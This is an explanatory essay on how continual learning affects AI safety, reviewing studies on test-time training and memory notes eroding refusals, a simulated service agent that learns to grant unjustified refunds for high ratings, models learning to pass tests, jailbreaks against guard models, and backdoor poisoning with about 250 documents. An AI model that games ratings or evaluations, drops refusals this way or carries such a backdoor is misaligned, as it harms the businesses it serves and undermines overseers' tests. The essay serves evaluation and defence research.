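Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran the most direct test of gradient steps at the moment of use in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*. They trained each model for one to ten steps before each answer, then restored its original weights. They gave each model 50 harmful requests, sampled ten answers per request, and counted a request as a failure if any answer was harmful. They discarded gibberish that began with "Sure, here is", which an automated judge tended to mistake for a harmful answer.

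When the only training text was the request itself, the average failure rate across seven models rose from 4% to 17%. Most of the increase came from the smaller models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to 38% and Llama3 8B from 2% to 24%, while Llama3 70B never got above 8% and Qwen3 32B stayed at 2% or below.

These rises call for some caution, because each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points and the failure rate varied erratically with the number of steps. Gemma 7B went from 10% to 18% after one step but was at 6% or 8% after two, five or ten. When the researchers repeated the test through a commercial fine-tuning service, neither Qwen3 8B nor the much larger GPT-OSS 120B failed once. The evidence that the training step itself weakens refusals is therefore moderate and mostly concerns small models. The content of the training text mattered far more. A few harmful examples raised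 the average failure rate to 94.9% when the models trained on them, compared with 10.9% when the same examples were only placed in the context.

These results all come from ordinary models with added training steps. There appears to be no published safety test of models built around fast weights, such as *Titans* or the model of Tandon and colleagues. The results above might overstate or understate the risk for such models. They keep some layers fixed, which could preserve refusals, but they also update on all their input, including text from strangers.

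Most of the runs by Antonelli and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, so they are also useful evidence about per-user adapters. Keeping the adapter small did not protect the model. The main difference is that these adapters lasted for one answer, whereas a shop's adapter would train on thousands of conversations and stay in place. No study here follows an adapter through months of retraining on one customer's traffic.

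### Notes

An agent that learns through notes can lose as much of its safety behavior as one that learns through weight updates, even though its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of benign work repairing real software, during which it wrote up repair strategies from its past attempts. They then tested it on requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on about a quarter of requests.

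A likely reason is that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that resemble the ones it saw in training. A harmful request on its own resembles them, but the same request after several pages of advice on how to complete coding tasks looks more like a coding task. Shao and colleagues offer a slightly different but compatible account, in which agents rely on past experience without reflecting on it.

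Their simulation of a service agent is the closest to the shop. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then deteriorated sharply. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. The timing is approximate because this is one simulation with only ten queries per test. Still, it suggests that behavior can deteriorate suddenly when an agent learns through notes, rather than gradually as it does with weight updates, which affects how often the agent should be retested.

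Memory clearly caused the unsafe behavior in their 40 hand-written cases, because none of the models behaved unsafely once the researchers removed it. In longer deployments the cause is harder to isolate. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents as harmless memories built up over many separate tasks, and found that agents without memory could also get worse over the same sequence of tasks. Some of the apparent damage from memory may therefore come from changes in the tasks. To separate the two effects, a study needs a comparison agent that does the same tasks without memory.

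### Long records and rewritten programs

A long context can disturb refusals even if it contains nothing for the agent to learn. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents whose contexts had been lengthened with other material. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Some models with context windows of a million tokens or more also lost over half their performance on harmless tasks by 100,000 tokens, so part of the change in refusals may be general confusion. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano are light, inexpensive models from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, because their refusal rates moved in opposite directions, a developer can't correct for length with a single adjustment and has to test each model at the context lengths it will meet in use.

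This experiment doesn't show what effect a month of real work in the context would have. The hand-written cases from Shao and colleagues are a better guide to that, because they put a record of past work in the context.

Good conduct can also disappear when software rewrites the program around the model. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds. The weights stayed the same, yet refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow made three attempts and combined them in a way that favoured detailed answers, which were often the harmful ones. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models edited small permission-checking programs to make them more efficient. Some of the edited programs began to reuse earlier permission decisions. They passed every test until the researchers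 introduced a new way of withdrawing permission. Then 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authorisation, while the original programs, which checked every time, were still correct. This is very close to the shop's problem, except that here the check is skipped in code that a programmer can read.

### The same experience in notes and in weights

These studies are hard to compare because they use different models, lessons and tests. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison between storing material in notes and training the same material into weights. It tests guard models, which check each request and either block it or pass it on to the main model. Guard models aren't agents and take no actions of their own.

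The researchers took Qwen3-8B as the guard and gave it pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless but similar. In one version, the guard turned these into notes about what to block and what to allow. In the other, the researchers used them to train a rank-16 adapter. They then tested both on a type of attack that had been absent from the material. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares,

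$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the share of harmful requests the guard blocks and $b$ the share of harmless ones it lets through.

| Guard | F1 on unseen attacks | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, still learning during the test | 90.9 | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Adapter, fixed during the test | 88.9 | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% |

The F1 scores are close, but the guards make different errors. With the adapter, the guard caught almost every attack but turned away about one harmless request in five. With the notes, it was more selective but missed about one attack in eight. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. A bank might prefer the adapter, while a shop that doesn't want to lose customers might well prefer the notes.

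The comparison also favours the notes, because the guard using them kept learning from the new attack during the test and the adapter did not. When the notes were fixed too, their F1 was 84.8, below the adapter's, so the advantage in the table comes from learning quickly during the test. Choi and colleagues say that notes and adapters rank differently depending on whether the test attacks were among those the guard learned from.

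The most useful finding for other systems is that lessons stored in weight updates spread further than lessons stored in notes. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, the original guard refused 16.0%. With notes it refused 9.1%, and with adapters trained for the unseen-attack test it refused 52.5%. A note affects only the requests that retrieve it, whereas a weight update changes the guard's judgement everywhere. In this experiment, the adapters taught caution, which spread to harmless prompts. It is reasonable to expect carelessness to spread in the same way, although the experiment did not test this.

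### Keeping the training in place

The simplest remedy is to include safety examples in every update. Training then minimises $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$, where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on examples of good conduct and $\lambda$ sets their weight. For the shop, the examples would include conversations in which the agent politely insists on the order number. Shao and colleagues tried a variant, a short round of safety training after self-training had finished. It raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training. Such examples also protect mainly the conduct they illustrate, which the developer has to think of in advance.

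A rough counterpart for notes is to put a reminder beside them. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovers a little over a quarter of what the agent had lost. In the cases modelled on sales, service, medicine and finance, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A reminder is easy to add and worth having, but an agent that still acts unsafely about half the time needs other safeguards too. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against misleading memories, unreliable tool results and biased feedback, and also found that fixed instructions in the prompt were not enough.

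Aether suggests repeating character training, which aims to give a model stable values and dispositions, before each new version is released. In a release cycle like Cursor's, safety work would then come last again, at least until the next version. Aether is cautiously optimistic about the idea but reports no measurements. Repeating character training has no obvious place in test-time training, where weights change partway through a document rather than between releases. There is also no true equivalent for agents that store what they learn in notes. Software can reload the developer's instructions at the start of each session, but the notes never overwrote the trained character.

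A third approach penalises distance from the released model. If $\theta_0$ are the release weights and $\beta_i$ measures how much weight $i$ matters for the conduct worth keeping, training minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \beta_i(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 .$$

The penalty discourages large changes to important weights but doesn't rule them out, and even a small change in the wrong direction may be enough to lose a habit. For notes, the size of a change is almost meaningless, since "refund after looking up the order" and "refund without looking up the order" differ by one word. A developer could instead measure how much the agent's answers to a fixed set of requests have changed. This works for any design, but it amounts to retesting.

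Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the penalty with a boundary. They look for a connected region $T$ of possible weights, containing the current ones, such that

$$\forall \theta' \in T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{P(X,Y)}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta.$$

Here $\phi$ scores bad behaviour on an example, $P$ is the distribution of examples and $\delta$ is the worst average that the developer will accept. Training can produce any update, but if the resulting weights fall outside $T$, software moves them to the nearest point inside. In the simplest case, $T$ is a box, with a permitted interval for each weight. If a weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and training sets it to 0.7, software changes it to 0.5. After several tasks, the weights must stay inside all of the regions at once. The guarantee holds regardless of what the new data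 was or who supplied it, which none of the other remedies can offer.

The guarantee covers only an average, so with $\delta = 0.01$ the agent could still skip the lookup on one refund in a hundred, and those could all be the expensive ones. It also covers only requests drawn from $P$, and customers may start asking for things that $P$ did not include. Because developers have only a finite sample from $P$, the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the researchers bound. If the safe region were tiny, the agent would be unable to learn much. In the researchers' experiments, $\phi$ was one minus accuracy on tasks such as recognising digits and objects in images, classifying hate speech and adapting to new languages. These tasks are very different from those of an agent with a payment system.

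No equivalent proof exists for memory. The existing proof lets the weights vary but assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, and notes in memory change the inputs. An agent's weights could stay inside the certified region for a year, and the agent could still stop checking orders because of one sentence in its notes.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that every update invalidates a model's test reports and approvals, since these refer to one exact file of compressed weights. It presents a learning method whose updates provably never change that file. This helps with tracking versions, but the model has still learned something, so a proof that the file is unchanged is no evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

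### Dangerous knowledge left out of training

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how, and a little further training can expose that knowledge. If developers remove the dangerous material before pretraining, an attacker has to teach the model the subject. According to Aether, O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that this kind of filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful ends.

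Supplying the material later, in the context or in notes, undoes much of that benefit. According to Aether, this is limited today because models can absorb and combine only so much from their context. An agent that keeps learning could work through far more. With notes, it could save one harmless-looking page at a time and later retrieve several together. With online fine-tuning, the material that the filter had kept out of the weights would gradually enter them.

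A second filter during deployment would help, but filtering is harder at that stage. A fine-tuning service can inspect a submitted dataset as a whole, whereas someone talking to a learning agent can spread the same content over months of conversations. If the agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can at least check that text as well as the agent's inputs. The original filtering may still be worth doing, because it shapes a model's tendencies early in training and means an attacker has to supply more of the dangerous knowledge. It would not have helped the shop, since an agent doesn't need dangerous knowledge to skip a lookup.

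## How long do test results stay valid?

A test on a released model estimates how often one fixed version of an agent fails on one range of requests. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, where $z$ is the system's internal state, testers draw requests $x$ from a distribution $P$ and estimate

$$f(z_{0,0}) = \Pr_{x\sim P,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid z_{0,0},\,x)}\big[y \text{ is a failure}\big].$$

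For the shop, a failure is a refund granted without an order lookup. The estimate applies to a real customer if the agent is still in state $z_{0,0}$ and the customer's request resembles the ones in $P$. The second condition is a problem for every test, but continual learning also breaks the first by changing the agent's state.

In a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez writes that an evaluation of a learning system has a half-life. Nobody seems to have measured that half-life, and the decay need not be smooth. Shao and colleagues studied a simulated service agent that behaved steadily for about 60 rounds and then got much worse.

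Test results can go out of date. Each customer's agent may also be in a different state, so even a recent result for one is weak evidence about another. The designs have these two problems to different degrees.

| Design | The tested state changes when | A result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Online fine-tuning | the developer releases new weights | all users |
| Per-user adapter | training changes the adapter or the base model | one customer |
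| Test-time training | the model reads another batch of text | one session, up to that point in the text |
| Retrieval memory | someone adds, edits or deletes an entry, or rebuilds the index | everyone who shares the store |
| Long context | new text arrives, or software shortens the record | one user or job |

With test-time training, the release test's result becomes valid again after each reset, but it doesn't cover the model after it has read 100,000 tokens of refund logs, unless the testers had the model read something that long before testing it. With retrieval memory, a test covers only the notes that its questions retrieve, so a test made up of messages about cracked kettles would miss the refund note.

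### The cost of testing every state

Suppose the agent skips the lookup with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out a given $p$ at 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which happens at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. Each trial must cover a separate situation, because six rewordings of one refund request are closer to one trial than to six.

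These figures are illustrative, except for the five-hour release cycle, which is Composer's fastest. If testing one state takes 3,000 trials at one cent each, a shared model that changes every five hours passes through 144 states in 30 days, and testing them all takes 432,000 trials and costs \$4,320. If a million customers each have an agent in its own state, testing every agent once takes 3 billion trials and costs \$30 million, and many of the agents will have learned something new before the round ends.

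Repeated testing also lowers the overall confidence level. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a version that is over the limit. If all 144 versions were just over it, about seven would pass. To be 95% confident in all 144 results together, testers can divide the 5% by 144, which raises the requirement to about 8,000 trials per version, or 1.15 million in total. A large company could still afford this.

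Testing a random sample of customers' agents takes fewer trials than testing them all, but it can miss a small group that always fails. Suppose a developer picks 3,000 agents from the million and gives each one trial. If none fail, the average failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if 200 of the million agents have learned to skip every lookup, leaving their shops with no check on refunds, the average failure rate is still only 0.02%. The bound is correct, yet a sample of 3,000 would miss all 200 agents more than half the time.

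Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testers should ideally check a learning system after each learning step, but that this is infeasible when the system learns often and separately for each user. Checking a single shared model this often looks feasible, and Cursor already does it, although Jackson and colleagues say that monitoring caught the fall in Composer's editing.

### Measuring change instead of starting again

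A cheaper approach is to ask how the current agent differs from the one that passed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a simple measure for this. If $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, passing the request to a person or authorising an action, then

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

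is the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose differently. Testers estimate it on a fixed set of requests. The measure works for any design, since it involves only what the agent does. A change in the value may be an improvement, so somebody has to look at the requests that changed. The measure also misses a change in what an answer says if the kind of outcome stays the same.

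Comparing only consecutive versions can hide a slow decline. If each of 144 updates changes 0.1% of outcomes, no single update looks alarming, but the last version could differ from the first on as much as 14.4% of requests. Testers should therefore also compare the agent with the released version. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's route through traffic, scores each update in a sequence of weight updates against the starting version, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with a different random seed, which helps separate the effect of update order from chance.

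Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds a check on the measurement itself. Before comparing two versions, he compares two samples from the same version, where any difference is noise. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and asked both a fixed set of questions. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points with modest numbers of questions.

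Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and its test results depended on whether reasoning was on. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share rose. A shop that tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money therefore has no valid result, even if the agent has learned nothing in between. In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change even though two of them did. The shop should therefore report its lookup questions separately, since a general safety score could easily hide changes in them.

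Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, allow for the fact that an update is supposed to change something. Before training, the developer declares a region $E$ of requests where behaviour may change. After training, the test measures leakage, the share of decisions that changed outside it:

$$\lambda(E) = \Pr\big[d_{f_0}(x)\neq d_{f_1}(x)\mid x\notin E\big],$$

where $d_{f_0}(x)$ and $d_{f_1}(x)$ are the decisions of the old and new models. If the shop retrains its agent on a new rule for damaged goods, $E$ might be all messages about damage. A changed lookup decision on any other message counts as leakage. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the test only compares the two models.

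Most of the measurements used multiple-choice and classification questions. Ordinary updates that taught a model a subject or a policy kept only about 7% to 36% of their changes inside the declared region. One medical update raised accuracy outside the region by 1.1 percentage points while changing 9.9% of the decisions there, so it would have passed an accuracy test. Leakage fell sharply when training also rewarded the new model for repeating the old model's decisions on a range of unlabelled requests. A few hundred to a few thousand requests were enough to show that updates trained this way leaked less than 5%.

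A limit of 5% is fifty times looser than the 0.1% in the earlier calculation. The limits also add up, so four updates that each change at most 5% of decisions could together change 20%, and after twenty updates the bound reaches 100% and is useless. The method does not work for open-ended chat, where grouping requests differently altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model had not changed. The shop might still be able to use the method, because choosing between looking up an order and paying is a decision, but the researchers did not test agents that take such actions.

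### Experiments that retest as notes build up

*Remembering More, Risking More* reports the most direct experiment on testing over time. The researchers built office assistants with eight kinds of memory and gave them a long series of routine tasks. Every 200 interactions, they ran the same 40 test requests using a read-only copy of the assistant's memory, so the tests couldn't change it. They also ran each request without memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the assistant was unsafe with it and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched a retrieved entry.

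Failures generally rose as the memory grew. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university office, designs that retrieved widely from old material reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent material stayed at around 10% to 20%. The researchers had picked requests that caused failures in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. Failures also rose with memory size on a random set of requests, but at lower rates. Forty requests are also too few for a strict bound, since even with no failures the true rate could be as high as about 7.5%.

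The same study tested coding agents on two platforms that keep memory in plain text files. The agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as unrelated notes accumulated. GPT-5.4's exposure rate was 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. With only 20 test tasks, the size of that gap is uncertain, but the gap is a good reason to test the whole agent, not only the model.

A second experiment shows why the timing of a test matters. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model repeatedly condensed its experience into general lessons. According to the study's project page, its scores in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, rose for about 20 updates and then fell, ending up below the score without memory. A test at the twentieth update would have measured the agent at its best and missed the decline. On a set of puzzles, GPT-5.4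 solved every problem without memory but only 54% after condensing the correct solutions to those same problems. Since the solutions were correct, the condensing itself caused the drop.

### Interference between updates

If testers knew which behaviours an update could affect, they could retest only those. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, defines interference as the expected divergence between an agent's policies before and after an update. In symbols,

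$$I = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D\big(\pi_{\text{before}}(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{\text{after}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. Suppose somebody edits one note, and the edit doesn't alter which notes any message retrieves. For a message that doesn't retrieve the edited note, $D$ is zero. Interference is therefore at most the share of messages that retrieve the note, multiplied by the largest value $D$ can take.

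This can greatly reduce testing. If 8% of the shop's messages retrieve the edited note, testers can draw trials only from those. If 240 trials produce no failures, the failure rate among such messages is below about 1.25%, so failures caused by the edit affect less than 0.1% of all messages. Reaching the same bound by sampling from all messages would take 3,000 trials. A change to shared weights doesn't allow this reduction because those weights are used in every answer.

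However, the assumption about retrieval is strong, since adding or rewording a note can change which other notes reach the top five. Rewriting the whole store, as in the condensing experiment, leaves almost nothing that testers can safely skip. Inhar's argument comes from a workshop position paper whose abstract reports no experiments.

A retest also has to distinguish damage from correct learning. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) borrows two terms from psychology to describe the damage. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14. If the agent keeps quoting 30 days, the old memory is blocking the new one, which is called proactive interference. If it applies 14 days to an order that the old rule still covers, the new memory has displaced the old one, which is called retroactive interference. A test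 that always required the original answers would mark correct use of the new rule as a fault. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) separately scores how well agents take up valid updates, keep what is still true, and resist misleading entries.

Even irrelevant notes can affect an agent, so comparing biased memory only with empty memory may attribute to the bias an effect that any notes would have. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore tests each agent with no memory, neutral memory and biased memory. The difference between the neutral and biased results is the effect of the bias, and it appeared in every model tested.

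### Testing where an agent might go

Nobody can test every state of every user's agent, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying trajectories, the paths agents take as they learn. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of an agent in sandboxes, closed test environments where each copy can learn over many sessions. The evaluators could script the inputs, simulate users who react to what the agent does, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause learning, run a set of tests and record the results.

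The records would then be used to train a monitor. Each example would pair the agent's state and its next interactions with the behaviour later seen in tests. The monitor would then forecast a deployed agent's later behaviour and estimate how uncertain the forecast was. For the shop, it might estimate the chance that an agent with these notes and ratings will be skipping lookups in two weeks.

In a sandbox, each trial is a whole simulated deployment. If 300 simulated shops run for three months and no agent picks up the habit, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of shops where an agent would pick it up in that time. This holds only if the simulated shops are like the real ones.

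Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal, both from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The first is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta_0$ between two states grows roughly as

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\gamma t}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

One generous rating at the wrong moment could cause two agents that started out almost identical to diverge. If the differences between them double every week, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends a forecast by only 3.3 weeks.

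The other objection is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. An agent that always looks up orders builds a record full of lookups, which encourages more of them. An agent that has begun to skip lookups collects good ratings for quick refunds, which encourages more skipping. A hundred sandbox runs could all settle into the first pattern without revealing the second. Sandbox testing can therefore prove that a danger exists but can't rule one out, however many runs it includes. An attacker can also look for rare inputs that ordinary customers would never send.

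They reply that nobody yet knows how common these problems are, and that testers can find out on today's agents. The shuffling experiments in *Remembering More, Risking More* offer a little evidence. When the researchers shuffled the same interactions, failures still rose with the amount of memory in most designs. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting, because an agent that was highly sensitive to order would be very hard to predict. A tree-structured memory was an exception, and its failure rate dropped substantially after a full shuffle.

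Developers can also choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive updates, which shrink the difference between two states. If each update cuts the difference by a tenth, less than 1% of it remains after 44 updates. Other options are to limit how much experience an agent can accumulate, or to stop or reverse learning when the monitor loses confidence. They accept that there may be no general-purpose learning system that avoids both problems, but say it is too early to conclude this. Their proposal is still mostly a research plan. The experiments on notes carry out only part of it, using scripted tasks and without forecasting later behaviour.

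*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises a more practical difficulty, which Aether credits to Alex Mallen. Evaluators may be able to write an artificial memory as large as a real one, but it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months. At the shop, a manager's exception in March might shape how the agent reads a complaint in April, which might then affect what it writes down in May. Invented notes wouldn't have that history. Testing copies of real agents avoids this problem, but Aether expects it to be expensive. Developers may instead test without realistic memory and hope that the results carry over. Aether is cautiously optimistic that this will be good enough when the lessons are text and the agent can't move far from the tested version. That seems a little too optimistic given the coding-agent results above, where failures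 increased even though the notes were harmless text.

### When to retest, and with what access

The simplest approach is to retest on a schedule. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), which is about whether agents use words the same way, proposes repeating each audit at set intervals on fresh examples. A term loses its certificate if the upper bound on its error rate passes a threshold, and systems that change faster need more frequent audits. The same rule would work for the shop's lookup test.

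Other triggers respond to events. Barez suggests a fresh evaluation whenever a system moves too far from its tested state. To work for every design, the trigger should measure behaviour, such as the share of fixed probe tasks whose outcome has changed. If the shop's software logs whether a lookup came before each refund, a rise in refunds without a lookup can also trigger a test. Such logs reduce the testing needed when each customer has their own agent. If they flag one agent in a thousand, testing only those agents takes 3 million trials for a million customers instead of 3 billion. However, the logs won't reveal an agent that has learned a bad habit but hasn't yet had occasion to use it.

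The tests must not teach the agent anything. Barez warns that under continuous evaluation a model may learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe. For all five designs, the remedy is to test a copy and then discard it. Switching learning off does not work for all of them, because a test-time training model with its updates off is a different and more forgetful agent. Testers should let the copy of that model update during the test. For an agent with a long context, they add the probe to a copy of the record.

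Fixed probe tasks, behavioural triggers and the rule about copies therefore apply to every design, although the copying tool depends on the design. An outside tester who can only send messages can still use the probe tasks, but can't tell which state of the agent is answering or whether it will remember the questions. The more efficient methods need more access. Retesting only the affected messages requires a log of which notes each message retrieved. Measuring leakage requires running the old version beside the new one. The internal readings that exposed the hidden shift in Kaplan's reasoning model require access to the model's activations. The forecasting monitors take the agent's current state as input, so a developer has to rebuild them for each kind of storage. *Remembering More, Risking More* includes a monitor for retrieval memory that reads the selected notes before the agent answers.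 It caught 97% or more of the failures that memory caused, but only about half of its alarms were correct, and it can't be used when the lesson is in the weights because there are no notes to read.

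## Can a filter decide what an agent may learn?

An admission filter checks an experience before it can change the agent's later behavior. Retesting can find a bad habit only after the agent has learned it, so a working filter can prevent the losses, such as improper refunds, that would occur before the retest. How well a filter can work depends on whether the agent learns through saved notes or weight updates, because the filter can check what a note says but can't predict how a training step will change the agent's weights.

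Suppose that after a day of refund conversations the shop's agent proposes the lesson "Customers dislike looking up the order number. Quick refunds get good ratings." A thorough filter would handle it in six steps.

1. Software labels the source. This lesson comes from customers' remarks and the agent's own inference, not from the shop's policy.
2. A classifier, often another language model, checks the content. The lesson contains no abuse and no request to break a rule, so a general safety classifier would probably pass it. A classifier with the refund policy in its context might not.
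3. Software looks for corroboration. Other conversations are no use here, since they would all confirm that customers like quick refunds. The shop's accounts are better, because they show whether the people who got quick refunds had returned anything.
4. Software quarantines the lesson, which means holding it where the agent can't use it, until that evidence arrives. Ratings come in within minutes, but the shop may not notice the missing kettles until it counts its stock.
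5. A person decides whenever a mistake would be costly. *RADE* argues for choosing these cases by how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is, and a lesson about payments clearly qualifies.
6. Software admits or rejects the lesson and records the decision.

### Where the filter goes in each design

| Design | What the filter can check | When it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Online fine-tuning | Conversations and ratings from all users | Before the next training round |
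| Per-user adapter | Conversations and ratings from one customer | Before that customer's next training round |
| Test-time training | Each passage the model reads | Before the weights change, in the middle of a job |
| Retrieval memory | The conversation and the exact note | Before saving the note, and again when the agent retrieves it |
| Long context | Incoming text and any summary of it | Before the text enters the context |

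A filter works best on retrieval memory, because it can check each note as well as the conversation that produced it, and an innocent conversation can produce a bad note. The filter also has to check deletions, since the agent can learn by deleting a line from its instructions.

With online fine-tuning, the filter sits between the conversation log and the training program. It can remove conversations, but it can't predict whether the model will learn a narrow or a broad rule from the rest.

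Dropping conversations from training can also teach an agent unwanted behavior, as it did when Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. In reinforcement learning, a dropped example contributes nothing to the gradient, just like an example with a reward of zero, so the agent avoids a penalty. The shop would do better to keep the conversations in which the agent skipped a lookup and give them a negative reward.

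A per-user adapter has the same problem, with less data. A single shop may produce only a handful of lessons a day, too few to show which are unusual.

In test-time training, every passage the model reads is a training example, so the filter has to act while the model is reading. It can switch individual updates on or off:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, a_t\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the filter admits the passage and 0 if it doesn't. Aether's post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that being able to turn off updates for particular inputs would help against both misuse and scheming. But the model of Tandon and colleagues updates in batches of about 1,000 tokens, so rejecting one sentence means either rejecting the whole batch or leaving that sentence out of the loss. The model also still reads the rejected passage through its attention window.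 If the passage affects what the model writes next, and the model then trains on its own writing, some of the lesson gets in anyway. Quarantine is possible only if software saves the fast weights from before the doubtful passage and can rerun everything that came after it.

Filtering a long context is awkward because the text that might teach the agent a bad lesson is often the text it needs for its job. The shop's agent has to read a customer's complaint, but the shop can keep that complaint out of the next customer's conversation. The best place for the filter is therefore the point where software saves or summarises the record.

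### A worked example

Suppose the agent generates 10,000 candidate lessons a day, of which 0.1% are bad. The filter catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Over 90 days it lets through

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 \times 90 = 45$$

bad lessons. It also rejects $9{,}990 \times 0.02 \approx 200$ good lessons every day, which makes the agent slower to improve.

Having a person review the rejected lessons would recover the good ones, but the work is dull. Of about 209 lessons rejected a day, fewer than ten are bad. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes seven hours, and the reviewer overturns 21 of the filter's rejections for every one they uphold. Reviewers may well start approving lessons without reading them. Sending them only lessons about payments, identity or permissions would take less time and would probably keep them more alert.

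The error rates in this example are optimistic. Choi and colleagues tested several existing guard models against six kinds of jailbreak. With LlamaGuard3, between 28.8% and 67.2% of the harmful requests still got an answer, and the guard blocked 3.4% of harmless ones. A filter with those error rates would admit roughly 260 to 600 bad lessons in 90 days and reject 340 good ones a day. In tests on agents, earlier guards blocked 28% to 85% of harmless tasks, and the researchers' own guard blocked 7% to 14%. Both kinds of test are harder than ordinary traffic because the harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones resembled harmful ones. However, the refund lesson would not need to be disguised to get past a filter.

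The 45 bad lessons that get through the filter are the ones that look most like good lessons.

If the shop keeps every note, its note store holds the 45 bad notes among about 881,000 good ones. If each request retrieved five notes at random, about one request in 3,900 would retrieve a bad one. Retrieval isn't random, though. If 800 customers a day ask for refunds and the bad refund note ranks in the top five for all of them, that one note affects 800 conversations a day, while some of the other 44 may never come up. How often the agent retrieves bad notes therefore matters more than how many there are. Someone who identifies a bad note can delete it.

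In shared weights, training blends the 45 lessons with everything else, and every request uses the weights they changed. Experiments on data poisoning suggest that even 45 examples among 881,000 could matter.

### How few bad examples are enough

Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted documents meant to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The intended behaviour was to produce gibberish.

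The backdoor's success depended on the number of bad examples rather than their share of the training data. With 250 poisoned documents it worked at every model size, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and with 100 it didn't work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to drop its refusals after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference.

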